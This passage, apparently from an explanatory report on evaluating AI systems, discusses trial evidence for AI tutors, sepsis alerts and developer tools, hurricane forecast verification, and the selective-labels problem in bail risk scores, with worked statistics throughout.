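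People also have to use the system about as much as they did in the trial, which may depend on training and support that the trial paid for. The model, its threshold, its instructions and the way its output appears on screen have to be the same too.

### Three trials of AI tutors

Three randomised trials of AI tutors reported in 2026 had very different results. Each gives its effect in standard deviations (SD), which measure how spread out students' scores are.

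Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial with 1,763 students in 12 junior secondary schools in Sierra Leone. Within each school and grade, researchers randomly chose half the mathematics classrooms to use Gemini's Guided Learning feature in half their lessons for eight weeks. The teacher introduced the topic, pairs of students worked through it with Gemini, and the class then discussed it. Students in those classrooms gained 0.26 standard deviations more than students in the other classrooms (95% interval 0.03 to 0.49), enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to the 60th.

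Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, followed students who were behind in mathematics at 18 Tennessee middle schools for two years. In each school, they randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend their daily remedial sessions on Khan Academy, a practice-exercise website whose AI tutor, Khanmigo, was one click away. The estimated gain was about 0.06 standard deviations per school year.

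*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, studied 2,379 undergraduates at the University of Maryland for one semester. Half of the 30 instructors, chosen at random, got a study assistant built on GPT-4o for their course websites. Among sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 SD lower where students had access to the assistant. Across all courses, grades were an estimated 0.29 SD lower with access, which was not significant at the usual 5% level.

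| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison group | Ordinary lessons | Remedial sessions, often with other mathematics software | Similar courses without the assistant |
| Use | About 15 hours of lessons | About 30 minutes of practice a week, mostly without the tutor | About 15% of students ever used it |
| Measure | Mathematics test by an outside firm | District's standard mathematics test | Final course grade |
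| Effect | +0.26 SD | +0.06 SD a year | −0.37 SD |

### Which differences could explain the spread?

The Maryland result is the hardest to explain by what the tutor did. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that about 40% of the few students who tried the tutor had only one session. If the whole effect came from the 15% of students who used it, their grades would have had to fall by about 2.5 SD (0.37 / 0.15), enough to move an average student to roughly the bottom 1% of the class.

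Access could have affected the other 85% indirectly, for instance if instructors changed how they ran their courses, and participation on the course website did fall by 0.90 SD. But with only 15 instructors in each group, chance differences in their teaching and marking could also explain much of the result. The trial is weak evidence that AI tutoring harms learning, especially because only two instructors had the assistant set to guide students towards an answer at the end of the term. The others left it set to answer directly.

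The university had planned to offer the assistant to all 40,000 students (Barshay, 2026, *Same researcher, opposite results*). Its provost said the study had no clear findings (Palmer, 2026, *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*), and the wider release is on hold.

Being at a university doesn't explain the poor result either. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) found a gain of 0.32 SD (95% interval 0.06 to 0.59) on exams that students took without AI. Instructors in that trial designed their own tools, such as practice tutors and role-playing exercises. Li and colleagues credit this freedom for the gain, but every instructor who used AI there had it, so their claim rests on a comparison with other people's trials, which differed in many other ways.

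Sierra Leone and Tennessee are easier to compare because both trials report hours of practice. In the second year, the Tennessee students averaged about 11 hours and gained 0.084 SD, or about 0.0075 SD per hour. The estimated gain in Sierra Leone was 0.016 SD per hour. The Tennessee students would have gained about 0.11 SD if they had practiced for 15 hours, as in Sierra Leone, at the same hourly rate. The extra hours explain only about 0.03 of the 0.17 SD gap between the two results, and the rest comes from a larger gain per hour.

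Several differences could have produced that larger gain:

- Of the 18 Tennessee schools, 14 used other mathematics software in at least some of their comparison sessions, so the AI programme had more to beat.
- Students in Sierra Leone spent their sessions talking to Gemini. The median Tennessee student sent Khanmigo a message in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake, and only 14.5% of all messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.
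- Each school in Sierra Leone had a monitor who charged the tablets and fixed technical problems.
- Half of the Sierra Leone test covered topics from the weeks of the trial, which probably made gains easier to detect than on a general test.
- The unit of measurement differs. The Tennessee gain of 0.084 SD becomes 0.116 if the researchers divide by the spread of scores in the comparison group instead of the spread among all students.

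The Tennessee gain may not be due to the AI at all. Oreopoulos and Low cite a separate study of Khan Academy without Khanmigo, which estimated gains of 0.0047 SD per hour on average and 0.0086 in the classes that practised most efficiently. Oreopoulos and Low's own estimate falls between those two figures. *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, by Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, reports a smaller experiment in the same district, which suggests that an AI tutor can add something when the exercises are structured so that students learn from their mistakes.

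Support may matter as much as the software. *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains*, by Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal, tested the effect of helping schools organise their use of Khan Academy. All 83 Indian schools in the study had the software. A ministry that copied the Sierra Leone programme without the monitors could not count on the same gain.

The mix of students could also change the result. In the Sierra Leone trial, the estimated effect was −0.08 SD in grade 7 and about +0.35 SD in grade 8. On these estimates, a district with equal numbers in each grade would average about 0.14 SD, roughly half the published figure. The grade 7 estimate comes from only 16 classrooms, so it could easily be wrong. But students who started with higher scores also gained more, and Tennessee's students were all behind in mathematics, which may be another reason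 for their smaller gain.

These comparisons can rule out some explanations but can't show which of the remaining ones is right, because the trials differ in many ways at once. To find out how much the monitors contributed, for example, researchers would have to randomly assign them to some schools and not others.

Even within one trial, the right figure depends on how long students will stay in the programme. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, prefers the estimate of 0.14 SD for a full year of active participation. That estimate is relevant to a school that can keep its students in the sessions all year. But students in Tennessee left the remedial programme as they improved, so a district planning a similar programme should expect a result closer to the average for everyone assigned to it.

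### One sepsis model at nine hospitals

The same software can be more accurate in one place than another. After the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model did poorly at Michigan's hospital, researchers examined more than 800,000 patient encounters from January 2020 to June 2022 at nine US hospitals to see what its accuracy depended on. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more patients with cancer.

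A likely reason is that very ill patients without sepsis can look much like patients with it. A fast heart rate stands out on a ward of people recovering from minor surgery, but many patients on a cancer ward have one. Nine hospitals are too few to separate the three factors, because hospitals that treat more cancer also tend to have sicker patients.

The researchers suggest that such models may be most useful at hospitals with less severely ill patients. Accuracy alone doesn't establish this, because a higher rate of sepsis also raises the share of alerts that are correct. Suppose a model catches 60% of sepsis cases at each of two hospitals. At the first, 2% of patients have sepsis and the model wrongly flags 15% of the others, so about 8% of its alerts are correct. At the second, 6% have sepsis and the model wrongly flags 25% of the others, yet about 13% of its alerts are correct. Staff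 at the second hospital get more alerts in total, but fewer false ones for each real case. A hospital therefore needs its own figures for both the total number of alerts and the number of false alerts per real case.

### A trial that developers no longer wanted to join

METR's trials of AI coding tools show how quickly a result can become outdated. In early 2025, 16 experienced developers listed tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly allowed or banned AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2% to 39%). The developers still believed AI was speeding them up, according to *METR's developer productivity research* (2026), so their impressions could not replace the measurement.

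METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimates that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero change, so headlines about an 18% productivity gain overstated the result.

METR considers the data unreliable, mainly because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common.

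Random assignment can't correct for the tasks developers held back, because they did so before METR assigned tasks. Suppose 100 tasks would take equally long without AI, and AI cuts the time by 10% on 60 of them and by 50% on the other 40. The average saving is 26%. If developers withhold those 40 tasks, even a perfectly randomised trial would measure a saving of only 10%.

Other problems arose after assignment. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks for which METR had banned AI, and one finished none of them. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken. Some developers also said the quality of their work differed with and without AI, so the times were not always for work of equal quality.

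METR believes the true speedup is probably larger than its estimates. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) re-analysed the data and found a speedup of 6% overall, 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. This supports METR's explanation, since developers had most reason to hold back tasks where they expected large savings. TFD estimated a speedup of about 20% by assuming that half the tasks and developers were missing, but this is a rough illustration because nobody has data on the missing tasks.

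The baseline, how well developers work without AI, may also be changing. A researcher on the first trial, quoted by Willison, said that long experience with AI could make developers worse at working without it. The measured speedup would then grow even if the tools stayed the same.

In early 2026, METR was working on a new experimental design. It was considering shorter, better-paid experiments, which might get more developers to follow the rules, and fixed tasks, which would stop developers from choosing what to submit. It also considered having each developer work entirely with AI or entirely without it. That would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but METR expects that even more of them would refuse to join.

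### What can stand in for a new trial?

A model can change before a trial of it ends. In a trial in Sierra Leone, the Gemini app moved from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.0 Pro after six weeks, so the gain of 0.26 SD can't be attributed to either model alone. Google and Fab AI allowed the update because ordinary classrooms would have received it too. An organisation that can't repeat a full trial after every update can use several cheaper checks, each with its own assumptions.

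The quickest way to check a new version of the model is to run it and the old version on the same stored cases. Suppose both score 1,000 past patients with sepsis. The new version catches 40 patients the old one missed, but misses 10 the old one caught. Its sensitivity is three percentage points higher, with a margin of error of about 1.4 points. If each version had scored a different 1,000 patients, the margin would have been about 4.3 points, because differences between the two groups of patients would have added noise.

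This check assumes that the stored cases resemble future ones and staff will respond to the new version's alerts as they did to the old one's. It works less well for a tutor or chatbot, because once the new version gives a different first reply, the student's stored answer no longer fits the conversation.

In a staged release, a few sites get the update first and the others follow if nothing goes wrong. This limits the damage from an obvious fault, but it assumes that the first sites are typical and that any harm will appear before the next stage. Rare harms probably won't appear that early. If an update seriously harms one patient in 1,000, there is about a 61% chance that a first stage with 500 patients will include no such case. The first stage would need about 3,000 patients for a 95% chance of including at least one.

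A staged release can also serve as a trial if the order is random. Li and colleagues randomly assigned classes to start using AI immediately or one term later. Every class eventually got the tools, which may make this design easier to accept than one with a permanent control group.

A holdback group is a small random set of cases that staff continue to handle without the AI's advice. It shows whether the system still helps after several updates, when the original trial is out of date, but its small size limits what it can detect. If a hospital network holds back 5% of 100,000 patients, the comparison is about as precise as a trial with 9,500 patients in each group. That is slightly too few to reliably detect a fall in bad outcomes from 2% to 1.5%.

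The method also assumes that the AI doesn't change how staff treat patients treated without it, and that people will keep working without it, which the developers in METR's study would not do. If staff or patients object to going without the AI, the hospital can keep using the old version for some cases, but that only shows whether the new version is better than the old one.

When nobody has randomised anything, analysts can compare the change at updated sites with the change at untouched ones:

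effect = (after − before at updated sites) − (after − before at untouched sites)

If deaths from sepsis fall from 12% to 10% on updated wards and from 11% to 10% on the others, the estimated effect is a fall of one percentage point. This assumes that both sets of wards would have changed by the same amount without the update. That assumption can easily fail if a hospital updates its worst-performing wards first, because wards that have had an unusually bad year tend to improve anyway.

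Li and colleagues combined this calculation with random assignment and compared each class with earlier terms of the same class, which makes the assumption much safer. Even then, the choice of method can affect the estimate. In Sierra Leone, the students who used Gemini happened to start with lower scores. The before-and-after comparison gives a gain of 0.32 SD. The main analysis, which adjusted for starting scores, gives 0.26, and an analysis with no adjustment gives 0.22.

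Researchers can also keep a trial running and add new models to it. *StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned students to different AI tutors, human tutors or no tutoring, and added new AI tutors as they became available. To compare models fairly, analysts should compare students who enrolled during the same period, since later students may differ from earlier ones.

Schools can run short trials, but dropout can easily make the results unreliable. In *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), students who used a science tutor called Medly scored 0.33 SD higher than those who revised as usual. However, 31% of the students who took the first test missed the second (33% of the control group and 28% of the Medly group). The estimated difference could be too high or too low, depending on which students left.

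### Approving changes in advance

Regulators face the same problem when a company wants to update a medical device they have already reviewed. In the United States, a significant change normally requires a new application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Since December 2022, the law has let a manufacturer submit a plan for future changes along with the device. If the FDA authorises this "predetermined change control plan", the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without applying again.

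Under FDA guidance finalised in December 2024, a manufacturer's plan for changing an AI device should have three parts. It should describe the planned changes, set out how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, and assess their benefits and risks. For a sepsis alert, the plan might allow retraining on recent patients, provided that the new version matches the old one's sensitivity on a separate set of records without producing more false alarms. A new use, such as predicting heart attacks, would fall outside the plan.

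Such a plan works only if the manufacturer can foresee the changes and choose tests that would detect harmful ones. If the tests cover only accuracy on stored records, an update could pass them all but display its alerts in a way that makes nurses miss them. To guard against this, the manufacturer could plan to release the update in stages and restore the old version if the number of unanswered alerts exceeds a set limit.

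## How is accuracy tracked when the truth arrives within days?

Hurricane forecasters learn within days where a storm went, whereas a hospital may need months of records to find out whether its sepsis alert still works after an update. Forecasts also can't change a storm's path, so hurricane forecasting shows what tracking accuracy can achieve under good conditions. It has become a test of AI too, because the US National Hurricane Center used AI weather models in its live forecasting for the first time in 2025.

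### How the Hurricane Center scores a forecast

Every six hours during a storm, the National Hurricane Center forecasts the storm's position and maximum wind speed at eight times, from 12 to 120 hours ahead. If forecasters issue a special update between the regular times, the Center still scores the original forecast. The Center's *Forecast Verification* dates the oldest forecasts in its archive to 1954.

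After the season, staff review all the data on each storm and settle on a "best track", which gives its position and wind speed every six hours. Track error is the distance between the forecast position and the best-track position, in nautical miles (1.85 km each). Intensity error is the absolute difference in maximum wind speed, in knots (1.85 km/h each).

The best track is itself a judgement. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) explain in *Forecast Verification Report* that analysts smooth out short wobbles, so the track can be 5 to 10 miles from the eye's actual position. The Center also judges its own forecasts against this track, although it compares every model with the same one.

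Google DeepMind's model was not available for the first two Atlantic storms of 2025. To keep such gaps from distorting the results, the Center compares models only on forecasts that all of them issued. The official 48-hour forecast had an average track error of 53.4 nautical miles over all 148 cases, but 49.2 over the 135 that every model covered. The other 13 cases had an average error of about 97, so they must have been hard to forecast. DeepMind's average over those same 135 cases was 41.4. Comparing it with 53.4 would have made its lead look like 12 nautical miles instead of about 8.

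Like-for-like comparison also has a drawback. The Center scores a forecast only if the storm existed both when the forecast was issued and at the time it was for, so this comparison doesn't penalize a model for predicting a storm that never forms.

A model's output also has to be ready in time for forecasters to use it. The noon run of the American physics-based model finishes at about 16:00, an hour after the Center publishes its noon forecast. The Center therefore takes the model's previous run, shifts it to match the storm's current position and strength, and scores the shifted version. This measures the guidance that forecasters could have used, much as a silent trial tests a hospital model using only the data that have already arrived.

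Finally, the Center compares each forecast with a simple statistical baseline. For track, the baseline uses the storm's recent motion and the behaviour of past storms, but nothing about the current state of the atmosphere. A similar baseline for intensity also weakens storms that cross land. Skill is the percentage improvement over the baseline:

skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

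At 48 hours the track baseline was off by 191.0 nautical miles and DeepMind's forecast by 41.4, so DeepMind's skill was 100 × (191.0 − 41.4) / 191.0, or 78%. The official forecast's skill was 74%.

A baseline helps distinguish worse forecasting from a harder year. The official 48-hour intensity error in the Atlantic was 13.7 knots in 2025, 37% above the average for the previous five years. But the baseline's error was 40% above its own average, because the season had three Category 5 hurricanes and many storms that strengthened suddenly. Official skill, the percentage by which the official error is lower than the baseline's, therefore rose slightly, from 39% to 41%. The baseline is a weaker guide to difficulty at long range. Between 1990 and 2009, baseline errors explained 67% of the year-to-year variation in official track errors one day ahead, but only 23% at five days.

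### The 2025 results

DeepMind's model produces a set of 50 forecasts for each storm, and the Center scored their average. These are the final Atlantic figures from Cangialosi and colleagues. The European and American models in the tables are the physics-based ones.

| Average track error (nautical miles) | 24 h | 48 h | 72 h | 96 h | 120 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 26.4 | 41.4 | 66.5 | 111.7 | 173.1 |
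| Official forecast | 31.1 | 49.2 | 81.4 | 113.9 | 168.5 |
| European model | 37.8 | 65.2 | 102.7 | 126.2 | 174.5 |
| American model | 46.0 | 78.9 | 128.6 | 221.3 | 362.3 |
| Baseline | 88.8 | 191.0 | 293.5 | 377.2 | 428.8 |
| Forecasts compared | 170 | 135 | 103 | 78 | 59 |

| Average intensity error (knots) | 24 h | 48 h | 72 h | 96 h | 120 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 9.4 | 12.3 | 14.6 | 17.3 | 21.9 |
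| Official forecast | 9.3 | 13.1 | 14.6 | 17.2 | 20.4 |
| European model | 14.8 | 24.3 | 29.6 | 32.2 | 35.3 |
| American model | 12.8 | 20.2 | 25.8 | 30.5 | 32.2 |
| Baseline | 13.7 | 22.9 | 31.0 | 35.0 | 37.3 |

DeepMind's track errors were 15% to 18% smaller than those of the official forecast at one to three days ahead. The difference had almost disappeared at four days, and the official forecast was slightly better at five.

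DeepMind and the official forecast were nearly level on intensity. In the final figures, DeepMind was ahead at three of the eight lead times, level at one and behind at four, although Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that it beat the official forecast at most of them. In the eastern Pacific, the official intensity forecast was better at all eight lead times, but DeepMind was clearly better on track from two days onwards.

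The small differences in these tables could easily be due to chance. Errors in forecasts for the same storm tend to be correlated, much like results for patients who share a clinician, so the 59 five-day forecasts provide far less evidence than forecasts for 59 separate storms would. One storm can also dominate an average. Hurricane Melissa alone raised the American model's track errors by roughly 20% to 30% at four to seven days, according to Local 10. Allen, Bruinsma and colleagues (2026) allowed for this in *AIFS-TC* by resampling whole storms instead of single forecasts when they calculated margins of error. They found no significant difference in intensity error between DeepMind and the official forecast across the Atlantic and eastern Pacific in 2025.

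Forecasters could consult DeepMind's output while writing the official forecast, so the official figures partly reflect its help. They don't show how well the forecasters would have done without it.

### Good on track, poor on wind speed

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts also runs an AI model, separate from the physics-based one in the tables. Local 10 reports that across the Atlantic and Pacific in 2025, the AI model had lower track errors than the official forecast, but its intensity forecasts were no better than the baseline.

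In the North Atlantic, Allen and colleagues found an average intensity error of 39.7 knots for the European AI model before any adjustment, compared with 10.6 for DeepMind and 11.9 for the official forecast. When they kept the plus and minus signs, the European model's average error was −39.7 knots, so practically every forecast was too low. Anyone who had chosen this model by its track score would have missed this error, which can make a Category 3 hurricane look like a tropical storm.

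The model divides the world into grid cells about 28 km wide, too coarse to capture the core of a hurricane. Its training also favours forecasts with a small average error. If a storm could be in either of two places, a weak storm blurred across both may have a smaller average error than a strong storm in the wrong one. This blurring lowers the forecast peak wind but may barely move the storm's forecast centre. DeepMind's model has an equally coarse grid, but its developers also trained it on the recorded positions and wind speeds of nearly 5,000 past storms.

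Allen and colleagues fixed much of the problem with a correction trained on the European model's errors for storms from 2016 to 2024. Claude Fable 5, an AI coding agent, built it in a few hours under one scientist's direction. On storms from 2025, the correction cut the worldwide intensity error from 28.9 knots to 10.8, close to DeepMind's 10.2. Those storms were already over when the correction was tested, and Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) notes that it does not yet cover the sets of forecasts that forecasters prefer.

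A good average intensity score can also hide large errors in the most dangerous cases. Forecasters call it rapid intensification when a storm's winds rise by at least 30 knots within 24 hours. Allen and colleagues found that the average error in these cases was about 20 knots for the official forecast and 24 for DeepMind's. Nearly all the errors were underestimates.

To score warnings of rapid intensification, the Hurricane Center divides the number of correct warnings by the total of correct warnings, missed events and false alarms. The score leaves out the many easy cases in which nobody expected rapid intensification and none occurred. The official forecasts from 2023 to 2025 scored higher on this measure than the models available to forecasters at the time.

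### The 2026 season

The 2026 figures are still preliminary. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Hurricane Center, compiled results up to 6 September for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. Local 10 reports that DeepMind's track errors at five days were up to 30% lower than the official forecast's. DeepMind roughly matched the official forecast on intensity, where the best results came from a weighted average of several models, corrected for their recent biases. In mid-October, Lowry (2026) reported in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* that DeepMind was still ahead on track.

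The 30% figure is probably a poor guide to the model's accuracy in the Atlantic. NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) counts ten named Atlantic storms, only one of which became a hurricane. Commander's *NOAA Appears to Signal Hurricane Season Is Over* (2026) reports 20 named storms and ten hurricanes in the eastern Pacific. In 2025, DeepMind already had a 22% lead at five days in the eastern Pacific but was slightly behind in the Atlantic. Comparing the 2025 Atlantic table with the combined 2026 figure could therefore make a difference between oceans look like an improvement in the model.

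DeepMind did well on Isaias, the one Atlantic hurricane. Conventional models first predicted a track towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind predicted one towards the western Florida Panhandle, where the storm came ashore (Meszaros, 2026, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*). Lowry describes an analysis by the weather company HurriLab in which DeepMind, three days ahead, predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours. The physics-based European and American forecasts put landfall a day or more too late.

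HurriLab's founder, Wallace Hogsett, previously led the Hurricane Center's adoption of AI models and co-wrote the scientific paper on DeepMind's model. While still at the Center, Hogsett warned against judging a model by one storm and said that traditional models had done better on some storms in 2025 (National Weather Service, *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*).

### Testing the AI models before relying on them

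DeepMind's developers and their partners at the Hurricane Center tested the model on past storms before using it live. They made all their design choices using storms from 2022, then fixed the design and tested it on storms from 2023 and 2024 (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026, *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*). For each test year, they retrained the model only on data up to the end of the previous year. They also used its forecasts from six hours earlier, because the latest one would have arrived too late for the current official forecast.

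The model then ran live from June 2025. Hogsett describes 2024 and 2025 as a period of learning how the AI models behaved and building trust in them. As forecasters gained experience during the 2025 season, they began to use the models alongside their other guidance. Local 10 reports that in September Google updated the part of the model that locates storms, so the 2025 averages cover more than one version.

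Alet and colleagues also tested whether DeepMind's forecasts would improve the averages of several models that forecasters already relied on. A new model can help such an average even if it is no more accurate than the others, provided that it makes different mistakes. If two models have typical errors of the same size, no overall bias and a correlation of ρ between their errors, averaging them multiplies the typical error by:

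√((1 + ρ) / 2)

With ρ at 0.9, averaging reduces the error by about 3%. With ρ at 0.5, it reduces it by about 13%.

Adding DeepMind's model cut the existing average's track error by 28%, mostly because the model alone was much more accurate. Intensity forecasts improved by 6% overall, and they give better evidence that combining models with different errors helps. At longer lead times, DeepMind's model alone predicted intensity less accurately than the existing average, but adding it still reduced the error at lead times up to five days.

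### Did warnings and evacuations improve?

Better track forecasts affect what the public sees. The Hurricane Center draws its forecast cone from circles wide enough to have contained two thirds of its track errors over the past five years. For 2026, the radius of the 48-hour circle in the Atlantic shrank from 67 nautical miles to 62, but a narrower cone doesn't show that the right people evacuated in time.

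Alet and colleagues estimated the value of better forecasts with a simple model of a decision. Suppose it costs C to protect a factory and L to be caught unprepared by hurricane-force winds. If protection prevents the whole loss, it pays when the probability of those winds exceeds C/L. Someone following this rule would have done better with DeepMind's probabilities than with those from the European physics-based model, whatever the ratio of C to L. The calculation assumes that people see the probability, work out their costs and act in time, and it uses no record of what they actually did.

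Hurricane Melissa devastated Jamaica in October 2025. *2025 NHC Verification Report Preview* (Cangialosi, Martinez and Papin, 2025) reports that the National Hurricane Center gave almost three days' notice that Melissa would strike as a Category 5 hurricane. The forecast record does not show whether that notice saved lives. To find out, researchers would need to know who moved to safety and when, and estimate what those people would have done with a less accurate forecast. Officials also need to know about flooding, but DeepMind's model does not predict rainfall or storm surge.

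The most accurate forecast may not be the easiest to act on. As Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in 2026, DeepMind's forecasts had the smallest average track error but jumped around, while the official track moved steadily east. Franklin thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner. Local 10 explains that the Center accepts some loss of accuracy for consistency because evacuations are costly.

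Researchers could test the forecasters' part of the process directly by having two teams draft warnings for the same live storms, one with DeepMind's output and one without. They could then score both drafts against what the storm did, since neither draft would affect its path. This test would not measure how the public responds to warnings.

### What other fields lack

Hurricane forecasters learn what the storm did regardless of what anyone decided, but a court that detains a defendant never learns whether that person would have returned for trial. A sepsis alert can also prompt treatment that prevents the illness it predicted, which makes a correct alert look false. A storm's position is fairly easy to agree on, but hospitals have several definitions of sepsis, which give different results for the same model.

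A hospital can still copy much of the scoring procedure, including the baseline. For a sepsis model, the baseline could be a rule that uses only temperature and heart rate.

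## How can decisions be judged when the outcome of the other choice is never seen?

When a judge detains a defendant, the court never learns whether that person would have committed a crime before trial. Statisticians call this the selective-labels problem, in which the records contain outcomes only for cases that received a particular decision. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) lists loans and healthcare among the other fields affected. A bank never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, and a doctor who decides against a biopsy may not learn whether the lump was cancer.

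Suppose a judge hears 1,000 cases and releases 700 people, 105 of whom offend before trial. The court can count those 105 mistaken releases, but it can't tell how many of the 300 detained people would not have offended if released.

The missing outcomes also make it hard to test a risk score. An analyst can compare the score with what the 700 released people did, but a judge had already considered those people safe enough to release. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that a model trained on such cases estimates risk among the kind of people judges release, while the court needs an estimate for every defendant. A defendant with a high score may have gone home because the judge heard about a steady job and a family nearby. High scorers among the released are then safer than high scorers in general, which makes the score look less accurate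 than it is.

### Randomising who sees the advice

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) shows how to avoid much of this problem by randomising whether the judge sees the AI recommendation. The judge still makes every decision, so a court can use this method even where the law requires a human to decide.

Random assignment gives the two groups of cases the same expected share of people who would offend if released, and the same expected share who would not. Each of these shares splits into people the judge releases and people the judge detains:

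- would offend = released and offends + detained but would have offended
- would not offend = released and does not offend + detained but would not have offended

The court can see the released part of each group's total. Because the two totals are equal, any difference between the groups in the released part must come with an equal and opposite difference in the detained part.

Suppose there are 1,000 cases in each group and the judge releases 700 people in each. Of those released, 105 offend in the group without the advice and 90 in the group with it. Let *a* be the unknown number of people detained without the advice who would have offended if released.

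| | Without advice | With advice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released, offends | 105 | 90 | −15 |
| Released, does not offend | 595 | 610 | +15 |
| Detained, would have offended | a | a + 15 | +15 |
| Detained, would not have offended | 300 − a | 285 − a | −15 |

The advice prevents 15 mistaken releases and 15 unnecessary detentions per 1,000 cases, so the judge makes 30 fewer wrong decisions. The total number of wrong decisions is 405 − *a* without the advice and 375 − *a* with it, but *a* is unknown and could be anything from 0 to 285. The judge's error rate without the advice could therefore be anywhere from 12% to 40.5%, but the advice lowers it by three percentage points whatever the value of *a*.

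The advice might also reduce one kind of error and increase the other. If the judge released 720 people with the advice and 108 of them offended, there would be three more mistaken releases and 17 fewer unnecessary detentions. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad each error is. If an unnecessary detention is ℓ times as bad as a mistaken release, then

change in harm = change in mistaken releases − ℓ × change in correct releases

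Here the change is 3 − 17ℓ, so the advice helps on balance unless a mistaken release is more than about six times as bad as an unnecessary detention.

The groups are equal only on average, so chance can still affect the result. In the example with 700 releases in each group, the 95% interval runs from about nine percentage points fewer wrong decisions to three points more. The court would need about 3,800 cases per group to reduce the margin of error to three points.

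The calculation also assumes that the advice affects outcomes only through the decision. That assumption would fail if the judge told defendants their scores and this warning changed their behavior. It could also fail if the analysis leaves out part of the decision. Suppose the advice leads the judge to release the same people but order some to report to a supervisor every week. If supervision prevents crimes, fewer released people will offend, and the calculation will make it look as though the judge got better at choosing whom to release.

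### The trial in Dane County

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied this method to a trial of the Public Safety Assessment in Dane County, Wisconsin. The assessment is a simple score that uses a person's age and criminal record to rate the risk that they will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A local formula turns the ratings into a recommendation. The judge could choose a signature bond, which releases a defendant on a signed promise to return, or cash bail, which the defendant must pay to get out. Some people pay cash bail and go home, so the court often sees how they behave, but it can't see how they would have behaved on a signature bond.

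In the trial described in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), a clerk numbered cases in order of arrival, and the judge received the score and recommendation only for even-numbered cases. Prosecutors could not influence the numbering. The same judge decided both kinds of case, so advice given in some cases could also have influenced decisions in the others. To limit this effect, the researchers analysed only each person's first arrest.

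The interim data cover 1,891 cases, about 40% of those in the trial. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the recommendations did not significantly change the judge's rate of wrong decisions, either overall or for men, women, white or non-white defendants. They describe the estimates as relatively precise. The counts that Imai and colleagues published from a slightly earlier version of the data give a sense of the uncertainty. Without the advice, the judge gave signature bonds to 705 of 943 people, and 211 of them committed a new crime. With the advice, the judge gave signature bonds to 705 of 948 people, and 202 of them committed a new crime.

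- Mistaken releases fell from 22.4% of cases to 21.3%, or by 1.1 points.
- Correct releases rose from 52.4% to 53.1%, so unnecessary cash bail fell by 0.7 points.
- Wrong decisions therefore fell by about 1.7 points, with a 95% interval from 9.0 points fewer to 5.5 points more.

This interval is wide compared with any improvement the advice could plausibly have made. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in a longer version of the same paper, report that the judge's decisions matched the recommendation in about 70% of cases without the advice and 75.5% with it. If the advice only moved decisions towards the recommendation, it changed about 5.6% of them. Even if all those changes had been right, the improvement would have been smaller than the margin of error of about seven points. Adjusting for defendants' records, as the researchers did, can narrow the margin, but the result is still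 much better evidence against a large benefit than against a small one. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, call the trial reasonably powered, which is too generous for the interim data if a drop of two or three points in wrong decisions would matter to a court.

Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, report the outcomes for the whole trial. The advice changed some decisions. Among people rated 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, the share given signature bonds fell from 58% to 45%. But 28% of defendants in the group with the advice committed a new crime, compared with 27% in the group without it, and the groups did not differ significantly in missed court dates, violent crime, days in jail or racial fairness. They conclude in the summary that the advice "simply had no effect", which is a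 stronger claim than a non-significant difference can support.

Griffin and colleagues suggest two explanations but are sure of neither. One is that the score was poor at telling risky defendants from safe ones. People with high scores missed court only slightly more often than people with low scores, though this comparison has a selective-labels problem too, since it leaves out anyone who stayed in jail until the case ended. The other is that cash bail rarely changes what people do. Griffin and colleagues estimate that only about 5% of defendants would offend or miss court on a signature bond but not on cash bail.

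If that estimate is right, decisions that score better on Ben-Michael's measure might prevent very little crime. The measure counts cash bail as correct for anyone who would offend on a signature bond, even if they would also offend on cash bail. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure that can give more credit for bail that prevents a crime than for bail that makes no difference. This measure requires stronger assumptions because it depends on each person's outcome under both choices.

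### The score or a language model on its own

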